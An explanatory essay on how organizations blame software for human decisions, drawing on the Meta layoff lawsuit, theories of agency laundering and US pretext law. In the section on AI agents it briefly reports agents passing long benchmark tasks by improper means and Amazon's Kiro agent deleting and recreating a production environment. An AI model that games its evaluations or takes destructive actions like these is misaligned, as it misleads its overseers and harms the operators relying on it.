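# Detecting When Organizations Blame Automated Systems for Human Decisions

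## What it means to blame a machine for a human decision

Organizations use software to help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan, whose benefits stop and who loses a job. When asked to explain a decision, they can point to the software. Often that explanation is accurate, but sometimes people inside the organization had already made the choice and blame the software for it. Telling these cases apart is partly a legal problem, because courts have their own methods for testing a stated reason (the explanation an organization gives to the person affected, the public or a court). It is also a technical problem, because a computer system can record what went in, what came out and who changed the settings in between.

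A hypothetical firm of 400 people dismisses 40 of them. The personnel director sends each a letter saying that performance software scored the whole staff from 0 to 100 and picked the 40 lowest scorers.

Suppose a company dismisses forty employees and sends each a letter saying that software chose who would go. The letter could be true: the directors decided to cut the payroll by a tenth, settled beforehand which data the software would use, ran it once, and dismissed the bottom forty without swapping anyone. Nobody knew the names until the list came out. The letter would be false if managers wrote the list themselves and ran the software a week later or never. It would be false for nine people if the directors removed nine favourites from the software's list and put in nine others. The directors might also have run the software, disliked the list, changed what the score counted, and run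 it again until the people they wanted to dismiss came out at the bottom. The letter would then be accurate but misleading. Because the letter is the same in all four cases, the employees can't tell from it which one happened.

### Four arrangements

If the system's output determined who was dismissed, and nobody chose the result or set up the system to produce it, the firm is telling the truth when it says the decision was automated. That may not be much of a defense, because the score could be inaccurate or unlawful, and somebody still chose to use it.

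The lunchtime list is a false attribution, because people made the decision and the firm says a system did. In principle this is the easiest arrangement to expose, since the firm would struggle to explain why a list of names existed before the system's output.

Masking means building or adjusting a system so that it produces a result people have already chosen. Running the software until it gives the directors' answer is an example. The software does produce the result, and an outsider who saw only the final run would see an orderly procedure. The evidence of masking is in the earlier runs and the changes between them.

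Nominal human review is the opposite practice. The system makes the decision, a person approves it without examining it, and the firm presents the approval as human judgment. In the invented case, the director would write that experienced managers had considered each employee, when those managers had only clicked "approve" forty times.

A dispute over layoffs at Meta, the owner of Facebook, involves something close to this last accusation. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and in July twenty-six of the affected employees sued. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports their allegation that a "constellation" of internal AI tools scored and ranked them using keystrokes, screen content and messages, and kept scoring them while they were on protected leave, which lowered their scores. *26 Meta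 employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) quotes the company's reply that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". A Meta personnel director told the court that business leaders had used neutral criteria, including job level, tenure, location and past performance ratings.

The judge, William Orrick, could not tell from the papers who was right. In July he found "serious questions" on the merits but refused to halt the dismissals. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* adds that he ordered Meta to explain how and why it selected four plaintiffs whose visas depended on their jobs. The workers' trouble, he wrote, was that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", which BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* (2026) treats as the main obstacle in suits of this type. By late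 August he had grown more doubtful. Miller's *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (2026) reports that he said the record did not persuade him that the workers would probably win, and that they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs in arbitration.

### Why most decisions are mixtures

Both accounts of the Meta layoffs could be largely right. Meta's criteria include past performance ratings, and the complaint alleges that AI-assisted tools played a part in performance reviews. A manager who sorts people by a rating that software helped produce has made a choice that the software influenced.

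Organizations normally divide decisions among many people and procedures, and they did so before computers. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) points out that employers, lenders and universities rarely left important decisions to one person's judgment. They used bureaucracies, with written rules and many people in set roles. Software takes over only some parts of that arrangement. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) distinguishes an organization's goals, the policy meant to serve them, and the handling of individual cases. It describes the handling of individual cases as a combination of people and machines, even in a heavily automated organization.

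The people using an automated system can affect outcomes more than its output does. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants gained more than black defendants did. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties loosened their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within any one county, the gains were similar. Other front-line officials have altered a system's inputs to get a result they thought just. Blaming "the algorithm" for these outcomes would be wrong, even though an algorithm was involved.

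People can also mistake a machine's decision for a human one. A recruiter may sincerely believe that she chooses whom to interview, but résumé-screening software has often rejected some applicants before she sees the pool. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) adds that software that only ranks applicants can have nearly the same effect, since the ranking determines who appears on the first few pages.

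Some of the confusion benefits the companies that sell these tools. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation but, when errors surface, point to fine print that requires a human to always make the final decision. A customer can therefore attribute a decision to the tool or to a person, whichever suits the occasion.

### What a system does when it "decides"

"The software decided" covers several quite different processes, and people keep different choices in each.

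A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote down. The 400-person firm might program it to list everyone who missed two annual targets and has less than three years' service. The same record always gives the same answer, and anyone who can read the rules can check it. People make almost all the choices when they write the rules, though those who write them aren't always the ones who were supposed to make the choices. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that where a policy is vague, programmers fill the gaps with their own judgment. A fixed form also limits what the system can take into account. In one American care programme, an assessor who had to record whether a patient had foot problems entered that there were none, because the patient was an amputee.

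A scoring model turns a person's record into a number. In the simplest kind, each item has a weight and the score is the weighted sum. Suppose the firm's score is half sales, three tenths manager's rating and one fifth attendance, each out of 100. Asha has 60, 80 and 40:

0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 62

Ben's scores of 50, 60 and 90 give him a weighted score of 61, so he is slightly closer to the cut. Swapping the weights on sales and attendance lowers Asha's score to 56 and raises Ben's to 73, although neither person's record has changed.

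In most modern scoring models, a training procedure finds the weights that best reproduce some target in past data, and people choose the target. If the target is the ratings that managers gave in earlier years, the model learns to copy those managers, including their favouritism. If the target is later sales, the model makes a prediction, but somebody has judged that sales are what the firm should care about. People also pick the data and the threshold, the score below which employees are dismissed. Narayanan complains that analysts often skip the threshold question by assuming a fixed quantity to hand out, when "nothing is truly fixed". The directors, not the model, set the firm's quantity at forty dismissals.

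Given a passage, a language model calculates how likely each possible next word (strictly, word fragment) is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. If the personnel director pastes in 400 appraisals and asks for the 40 weakest employees, the model will produce 40 names and, on request, a paragraph of reasons for each. It generates those reasons word by word in the same way, so they may read well and still fail to describe what led to the name.

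When an organization uses a language model, people choose the model, the documents it receives and the prompt, meaning its instructions. "Explain why the Leeds office is the weakest" assumes a conclusion that "Who are the weakest performers?" leaves open. Because the model usually picks among likely words partly by chance, the same prompt can also produce a different list on a second try, and a director can rerun it until the list suits them. Masking a decision with a scoring model requires someone who can change the formula, but with a language model it takes a few minutes and no technical skill.

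All three kinds leave people one more choice, whether to follow the output. Judges who depart from risk scores often do so for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as a young defendant's lower culpability. In one study that Narayanan cites, a tenth of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. When a firm feeds the output straight into its payroll system, someone makes this choice once, by connecting the two, instead of case by case.

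### Agents that work alone

Until recently, people could roughly check a claim that a machine had done something by asking whether the machine was capable of it. In 2020, few people would have believed a manager who said that software had read 400 personnel files, weighed them and drafted a restructuring plan. In December 2026 that check is nearly useless, because software can plausibly do such work.

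The change comes from AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools. An agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and continues without a person approving each step. The research organization METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. METR (2026) reported in January 2026 that its enlarged test suite had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do, and a month later it wrote that it had to build much longer tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, is about 12 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. If that pace held through the year, the best models would reach roughly 60 hours by December. This is an extrapolation, since METR's table has no figures for the newer models, and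 the uncertainty in the doubling time alone allows anything from 45 to 90 hours.

These tests mostly cover software and research engineering, so they are weaker evidence of how well agents judge staff. Reviewers also found that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours, the agent had passed by improper means. That complicates blame, because an agent can reach a result by a method that nobody requested or noticed. Still, "the AI did it" is now often a correct description of what carried out the work, which makes false uses of the claim more believable.

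Blame can be hard to assign even in a well-documented case, such as an outage at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025 a cost-reporting service failed in one of its 39 regions. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", in the words of an anonymous source quoted by TechTarget. Amazon told CRN, for *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the mistake, but that in this case an AI agent did.

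Amazon sells Kiro, so it had an interest in blaming people, the reverse of the incentive behind the dismissal letter. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a later run of incidents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor and that, according to CNBC, the reference was removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI. The removal alone proves little, since people also correct drafts for honest reasons. The two sides mostly agree about what happened in the December outage, but one is describing which actor performed the deletion and the other whose mistake made it possible.

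### Cause, reason and liability

The Amazon argument mixes up questions that need separate answers: who caused the outcome, what the real reason was, and who is liable.

A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome. In the 400-person firm, nobody would have been dismissed if the directors had not decided to cut forty jobs, and different software would have selected different people. Both the decision and the software were causes, and naming one does not rule out the other. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that once people have found a computer to explain a harm, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, where identifying the bullet as a cause does not settle who is responsible.

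The real reason for a decision is why the people who made it acted. Suppose the directors wanted to get rid of staff who had complained about unpaid overtime, and adjusted the software's scoring until those staff ranked at the bottom. The software is then a cause of the list of staff to dismiss, but the reason for the list is the complaints. The low scores are a pretext, the legal term for a stated reason that is not the real one. Even a complete and accurate technical account of how the software arrived at each score would miss this unless it also covered who had changed the scoring and why.

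The law can hold someone liable who had no bad motive and did not make the selection. Cooper and colleagues observe that a society may hold people accountable because of their position in an organization or their ability to pay. The Meta workers rely on a doctrine of this type, disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job does not require it. That claim could succeed without proof that anybody at Meta wanted to punish people for taking leave, and even if Meta's account of its own motives were honest.

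Agency laundering, which *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2021) examines at length, means hiding one's moral responsibility behind a technology. Its central step is going from "the software caused it" to "so none of us has to answer for it." In *The Algorithm Made Me Do It and Other Bad Excuses*, Krystosek argues that if a court would find liability when a person did something, it should also find liability when an algorithm did it, and assign that liability to the algorithm's owner. Otherwise firms could use algorithms to do what the law forbids them to do directly. Krystosek allows a rare exception for closely regulated systems with a clear public-health benefit, modeled on the American scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines and shields the makers from lawsuits. Performance software would not qualify. Under such a rule, the directors' letter would not protect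 them from liability, but the forty would still not know why they had lost their jobs, and they would have to find out for a claim that depends on motive, such as retaliation for complaining.

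## Philosophical accounts of responsibility hidden behind technology

A director who dismisses forty people owes them an explanation even if no court would make the firm pay. Philosophers who write about blame and technology mostly start from this duty to explain and ask what happens to it when a machine is involved in the decision.

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham give the most detailed account in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They borrow a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship. The captain has role responsibility, because commanding a ship obliges a person to anticipate storms and rocks. The captain is also causally responsible, because any explanation of the wreck must include the drinking. The third condition is capacity. Someone who drank because of severe clinical anxiety, or who had no access to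 the relevant facts, may not be to blame. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if role, cause and capacity all apply. Other people may then demand the person's reasons and intentions, and the person should be able to supply them.

### Laundering and honest delegation

Their main example has no computer in it. A department chair at an invented university controls the curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies, but doesn't want a fight with the phlogiston specialists. So the chair hands the question to a committee of people who already want the field gone. When the specialists complain, the chair replies that the committee decided. According to Rubel, Castro and Pham, a person launders their agency when all of the following are true:

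1. The person is morally responsible for some area. The chair is responsible for the curriculum.
2. The person ensures that something else (a process, a machine, another person) has a causal part in that area. The courses would have survived without the committee's work.
3. The person credits that thing, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability. Appointing a committee implies that it will weigh the evidence.
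4. The person thereby hides how much they did to cause the outcome. The chair picked the members to get the result.
5. The person therefore fails to account adequately for what happened.

This is a distinct wrong because the chair gives no account of packing the committee. Colleagues can ask why there was a committee, but they don't know to ask why the chair packed it. This is wrong even if abolishing phlogiston studies was the right decision.

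In a variation, nearly everyone in the department opposes the field, so any full committee would vote it down. The chair foresees this but delegates the decision anyway because of a belief in democratic governance. Rubel, Castro and Pham do not count this as laundering, even though the chair foresaw the result, because the delegation is the only action the chair has to explain and the chair can explain it truthfully.

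On this definition, many false attributions are not laundering. If the directors of the 400-person firm wrote the list themselves and never ran the software, the software played no causal role, and Rubel, Castro and Pham would call the letter a plain denial of responsibility. If the directors instead reran the software until it produced the names they wanted (masking), their case would be much closer to the chair's, because the software did help cause the list.

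### Four test cases

In 2017 ProPublica reporters found that Facebook's advertising system offered "Jew hater" as an audience. They paid $30 to promote three posts to almost 2,300 people listed under that and similar topics, and Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes (*Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach Jew Haters*). An algorithm had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote that the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

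Rubel, Castro and Pham accept that this was true but still accuse Facebook of laundering. In their view, Facebook saved labour by building a system that sold audiences with almost no human checking, then pointed to the algorithm instead of explaining that choice. They hold that users and advertisers were also to blame, but that this does not excuse Facebook. Its promise to fix the problem does not excuse it either, since the promise shows that the problem was within its control. Their verdict seems less secure than they suggest, because they quote one clause of Sandberg's post, and whether Facebook failed to account for itself depends on what the rest of the post said about why there was so little checking.

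Rubel, Castro and Pham reach opposite verdicts on two similar Uber practices. The company's app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal, say $50 for the shift, and offers the next ride before the current one ends. Critics call this manipulative, but the three don't consider it laundering, because Uber's part in it is plain and a spokesperson described the tactic openly to the New York Times. The app also tells drivers when to expect surge pricing, the higher fares Uber charges when riders outnumber cars. Drivers who respond add to the supply of cars, so the surge can vanish by the time they arrive. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber defined the surge periods and sent the prompts, so Rubel, Castro and Pham find that the appeal to the market hides what the company did.

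These verdicts differ because of what Uber said about each practice, so a small piece of evidence can change how the concept applies. Kalanick's remark is fairly weak evidence. It comes from a 2015 article about a separate dispute over "phantom cars" on Uber's map, and it shows little about how the company answered drivers who followed a prompt and found ordinary fares.

The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary program that estimates each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The 2019 article version of *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* reports that in the first three years the district "exited" between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers could not audit their scores. The district told them it would not correct an individual score, because doing so meant paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher and might change all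 the other teachers' reports. The teachers sued, and a federal court agreed the district had violated their right to due process.

The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel, Castro and Pham reply that this defense is beside the point because student progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association had warned that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. They conclude that the district gave dismissed teachers a faulty explanation and so laundered its agency. Their account doesn't suggest that officials picked the names in advance, so an organization can launder its agency through software that really did rate people and that nobody rigged. They don't ask why only some teachers with the bad rating were exited. Most were not, so a low score can't by itself explain why particular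 teachers were.

In the last case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. The Wisconsin judge who sentenced him referred to COMPAS, a commercial tool that had classed him as a high risk for reoffending, but also cited his admitted conduct and his behaviour under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because these independent factors supported it. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. Rubel, Castro and Pham regard this ruling as a model of how to avoid laundering because it leaves the judge answerable. A judge who merely wrote that he agreed with the COMPAS report would have laundered his agency, even if the sentence was right.

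They admit that the Loomis judge might have been confabulating, meaning that he sincerely gave his own reasons for a conclusion that came from the score. His explanation would then have hidden the software's role in the sentencing. Their verdict depends on his stated reasons being his real ones, which a person challenging nominal human review would dispute.

### When nobody could have known

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for some harms. In his account, a person is responsible only if they have control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. An operating manual passes control of a machine from its maker to its operator by stating what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the machine's behavior unless it departs from the specification, in which case the maker is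 responsible.

Machines that keep learning after delivery upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker could not have predicted the delay, because the elevator has changed its own parameters since installation, and could not have ruled out such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

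The usual reply to Matthias is that he overlooks human decisions made earlier. In another of his examples, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Rubel, Castro and Pham focus on the manufacturer, who might have sold a heavy, unpredictable toy without testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If that manufacturer claimed that the learning process was opaque and nobody could have foreseen the injury, the claim would itself be laundering. They leave open whether real gaps exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Matthias had allowed in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

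His argument is little help to the directors of the 400-person firm, because they set the weights in their formula and the formula did not change while it ran. The argument applies better to an AI agent that chooses its own steps, though somebody still decided to give the agent the personnel files.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people blame an operator who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In these cases, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

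Elish discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed that too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running although a pipe had been causing trouble for weeks. Elish argues that the coverage singled out the operators and overlooked the designers and managers who had shaped their choices, but doesn't claim that the operators did everything right.

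Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed patients in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. She therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicized accident, when reporters and officials are looking for an explanation.

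These writers would approach the same fatal crash differently. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, summarized in KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, in the last six seconds before the crash the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It registered that emergency braking was needed, but the car's settings blocked emergency braking under computer control, and the system had no way to alert Vasquez. She was reportedly streaming a television show. Prosecutors concluded that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and, LAist reports, received three years of supervised probation.

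Someone following Matthias would ask whether anybody could have predicted what the car did. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the particular misclassifications, but people had chosen the fixed braking setting, so any responsibility gap is small. Elish would compare how much control Vasquez had with how much of the blame she took. Her streaming makes her more than a bystander, but it doesn't explain why the car gave her no warning. Rubel, Castro and Pham would ask how Uber explained its own choices, and whether putting a person behind the wheel implied a safeguard that she could not provide. They note that an organization can launder its agency through a human operator just as well as through a machine. The personnel officer who clicks "approve" forty times could end up in a similar position, blamed for a list she had no real chance to change.

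### Laundering by accident

The department chair planned the deception, but Johnston (2023) argues in *The Algorithm Decides* that people can also launder their agency without meaning to, often while trying to be helpful. For example, someone explaining an opaque system to a rejected applicant might say, as an analogy, that the algorithm looked at the application and decided it was too risky. The applicant then believes a machine made a judgment, and has a harder time seeing whom to challenge. Johnston thinks a good explanation can close a responsibility gap, but only if it avoids this kind of language.

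*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gives a practical way to spot such language by checking for verbs that people strongly associate with human activity and for sentences that make the AI the agent of the action. "The software decided that you should go" has both features. "We dismissed the forty people with the lowest scores" makes the speakers the agent, so the reader knows whom to ask about the decision.

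Cooper and colleagues argue that calling a system intelligent already sets it up as something to blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but adds that researchers still need controlled, long-term studies of whether such framing has these effects.

Laundering is less clearly wrong when nobody intends to hide anything. Rubel, Castro and Pham say that their definition seems compatible with inadvertent laundering, and they leave its moral importance for later work. None of their five conditions mentions intent, and in the Facebook case they say it doesn't matter whether the company knew of the problem or was merely negligent. Yet they distinguish the scheming chair from the democratic one by saying that the scheming chair set up a sham committee to avoid having to explain, which is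 a difference in purpose. Without that difference, a chair who sincerely believed in committees but explained the process badly would start to look like a launderer.

The concept can probably survive this if the test is whether the explanation is adequate, and purpose affects only how much blame the explainer deserves. The rejected applicant is equally stuck whether the misleading sentence was meant to deceive or came from a well-meaning clerk. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) supports a view of this sort, arguing that design choices which make people more likely to mistake a system for a moral agent are themselves moral acts, so carelessness about them can be wrong. An organization that uses a clumsy phrase but explains, when asked, who chose the software and why has done little wrong. It is much harder to excuse one that is asked and keeps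 repeating the phrase. On this reading, though, "laundering" no longer implies dishonesty, so anyone who makes the accusation should say whether they are alleging it.

### What the theories leave to evidence

The dismissed employees could use these accounts to work out which facts to look for. They would want to know who had authority over the layoffs, whether the software changed who was on the list, and what the directors knew about the names before the software ran. They would also compare what the firm said about the software's neutrality with what it said when someone asked about the settings. If a junior employee signed the list, it matters whether that person could have refused.

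Philosophical analysis can't show which of these facts are true of a particular firm. The scheming chair and the democratic chair could leave identical committee minutes. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as a message the chair sent while choosing the members.

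## How courts test whether a stated reason is true

Judges regularly face cases in which someone has given a respectable reason for a decision and nobody has found a message showing that the real reason was different. American courts have developed their most detailed method for handling this in employment discrimination cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and employers who do so rarely put it in writing. Courts therefore test the employer's explanation and use the result as evidence of motive.

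### Who has to show what

The method comes from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in St. Louis during a general layoff in 1964. He protested that the company's hiring and firing were racially motivated, and at one protest he and other activists stopped their cars on the roads to the plant at the start of the morning rush. He pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. When the company advertised for mechanics the next summer, Green applied. The company turned him down, citing the roadblock and a later protest at which someone had padlocked the door of an office building with people inside.

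The justices unanimously set out an order of proof. The employee starts with a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. Green could make one by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. These facts rule out two common innocent explanations, that he couldn't do the work and that there was no vacancy, but they don't prove racism. The company must then give a legitimate reason, and the roadblock was one. After that, the employee gets a fair chance to show that the reason is a pretext. The Supreme Court suggested that Green find out whether the company had kept or hired white workers who had done similar things. Green lost the new trial.

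In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer only has to produce evidence of a reason for its decision, in terms clear and specific enough for the employee to contest it. The appeals court had required the employer to prove that its stated reason was the real one. The burden of persuading the judge or jury stays with the employee throughout. The employee can meet it by showing that a discriminatory reason more likely motivated the employer, or that the employer's explanation is "unworthy of credence".

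The dismissal letter from the 400-person firm would probably pass at this stage even if it was false, because the firm would need only some evidence that software ranked the staff and that the firm dismissed the bottom forty. The employees could object, with some support from *Burdine*, that "the software selected you" is too vague, since nobody can rebut a score without knowing what it measured.

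### Why catching a lie may not be enough

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house run by Missouri's prison department, proved that his employer's stated reasons for firing him were false. The employer said he had committed serious and repeated rule violations. The trial judge found that Hicks's colleagues had got away with worse, and that his supervisor had provoked the final quarrel to create grounds for dismissal. The judge still ruled against Hicks, because he had proved that there was a campaign to get rid of him but not that it was motivated by race. The motive might have been personal dislike, although the employer had not offered that as its reason.

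Hicks's lawyers argued in the *St. Mary's Honor Center v Hicks Brief for Respondent* that this was illogical. Under the existing rules, an employee who makes a prima facie case wins if the employer says nothing. Hicks had made a prima facie case and also rebutted every reason his employer gave, so he seemed worse off with a dishonest employer than with a silent one.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer's stated reason may infer discrimination from that disbelief together with the prima facie case, with no further evidence, but need not do so. The majority reasoned that Title VII prohibits discrimination, not lying. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, imagined a company whose hiring officer rejects an applicant and then leaves on bad terms before the trial. The company has to explain a decision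 it knows only second-hand. Scalia thought that a company that gets the explanation wrong shouldn't automatically be liable for discrimination that the jury doesn't believe happened.

Scalia's example fits software fairly well. A personnel director may tell a court in good faith that a scoring model ranks people on sales, unaware that the vendor changed the formula last year. That mistake is weak evidence of motive. It is much harder to be innocently mistaken about whether the directors wrote the list of names themselves. A court therefore has more reason to draw an inference about motive from a false claim that the software chose the names than from an inaccurate description of how the software works.

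Some appeals courts had gone further than *Hicks* and required extra evidence of discrimination on top of proof that the stated reason was false. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old factory supervisor, was fired, according to the company, for keeping false attendance records. He testified that the automatic time clock often failed to read workers' cards, and that when it did, he checked who was at their stations and filled in the times by hand. He also testified that the manager behind the dismissal had told him he was too old for the job. A jury believed him, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court restored it. An employer can still win if the record conclusively shows some other, lawful reason, or if the employee has raised only weak doubts and there is plenty of independent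 evidence that no discrimination occurred.

### Where the framework stands in 2026

The framework's powerful critics object mainly to its use at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial if the two sides have no genuine dispute about an important fact. The Court wrote *McDonnell Douglas* for a case that had already been tried, but lower courts use it to decide which cases go to trial. The critics say that some judges make employees disprove the employer's reason at this stage, when employees should only have to show that a jury could reasonably find for them. They add that since 1991 Title VII has let an employee win by showing that race or sex was one motivating factor among several, even if the stated reason was partly true. This bears directly on decisions that involve software, because most of them have more than one reason. For example, a dismissed worker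 might have had a poor score and also have been on a director's private list.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, criticized the *McDonnell Douglas* framework in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*. The National Law Review quotes his view that the framework had caused "widespread confusion". Three months later, the Court decided *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that a state agency had passed her over for promotion and then demoted her in favor of gay colleagues. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had required her to show additional "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency discriminated against the majority. The justices unanimously threw out that requirement, so employees from majority and minority groups now make the same initial showing.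 They assumed that the framework applied without deciding whether it should. Thomas, again joined by Gorsuch, wrote separately that it had no basis in the text of Title VII. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects the Application of a Heightened Pleading Standard*, he would be willing to consider whether it is "a workable and useful evidentiary tool".

Employees responded with petitions, and the Court has refused several of them. It refused *Huber v. Westar Foods* in December 2025, which left the appeals courts divided over how much employees must disprove, according to Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026) reports that it refused *Licinio v. New York* without comment on January 12, 2026. The justices were due to consider two more petitions on September 28.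 One, Mays and Biggerman's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), asked the Court to overrule *McDonnell Douglas* on behalf of William Shelton, a Black police officer whose employer said it fired him over rap videos he had posted. His fallback question, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2*, is whether an employee must disprove the stated reason at all when the law allows for several motives. The other petition, *Emily Laughlin v. Miami-Dade County, Florida* (2026), challenged only the requirement to prove pretext at summary judgment. Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports that the Court declined another request to revisit the framework in October.

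Lower courts therefore still use the pretext test, some reluctantly. In 2026 a Procter & Gamble employee named Holloway asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, to abandon it. The judges replied that "however convincing this call may be", precedent bound them. *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* (The Employer Handbook, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, two of the three judges said they would welcome a future case designed to end the test. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, already lets employees reach trial another way, by presenting a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence. In December 2025 it faulted a judge for confusing this approach with the pretext test.

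If the Supreme Court drops the framework, *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that judges will end far fewer cases at summary judgment and that more will settle or go to trial. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* said the justices could make a smaller change and tell lower courts to apply the ordinary summary judgment rule. Either change would help employees who suspect their employer is falsely blaming software, because they would be more likely to reach a jury before working out exactly what the software did.

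### The usual proofs of pretext

Employees would keep challenging stated reasons with much the same evidence under any of these rules, because most of it is what anyone would notice in a doubtful story.

In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (2001), the Fourth Circuit held that the retailer's different justifications at different times for not hiring a Hispanic applicant were in themselves evidence of pretext. A firm that tells its staff "the software chose" and tells a court "our managers chose" would face the same problem. A firm can add detail to its explanation without contradicting it, and may have to add a good deal if it has only just learned how its vendor's product works.

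Courts also consider departures from normal procedure. The Supreme Court listed them as evidence of improper motive in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), where the challengers lost partly because the village had handled their rezoning request in the usual way. In *Rudin v. Lincoln Land Community College* (2005), the Seventh Circuit sent a rejected instructor's claim to trial partly because the college had not followed its own hiring procedures. With software, the departure might be a scoring run outside the annual cycle or a list that someone edited by hand after the run.

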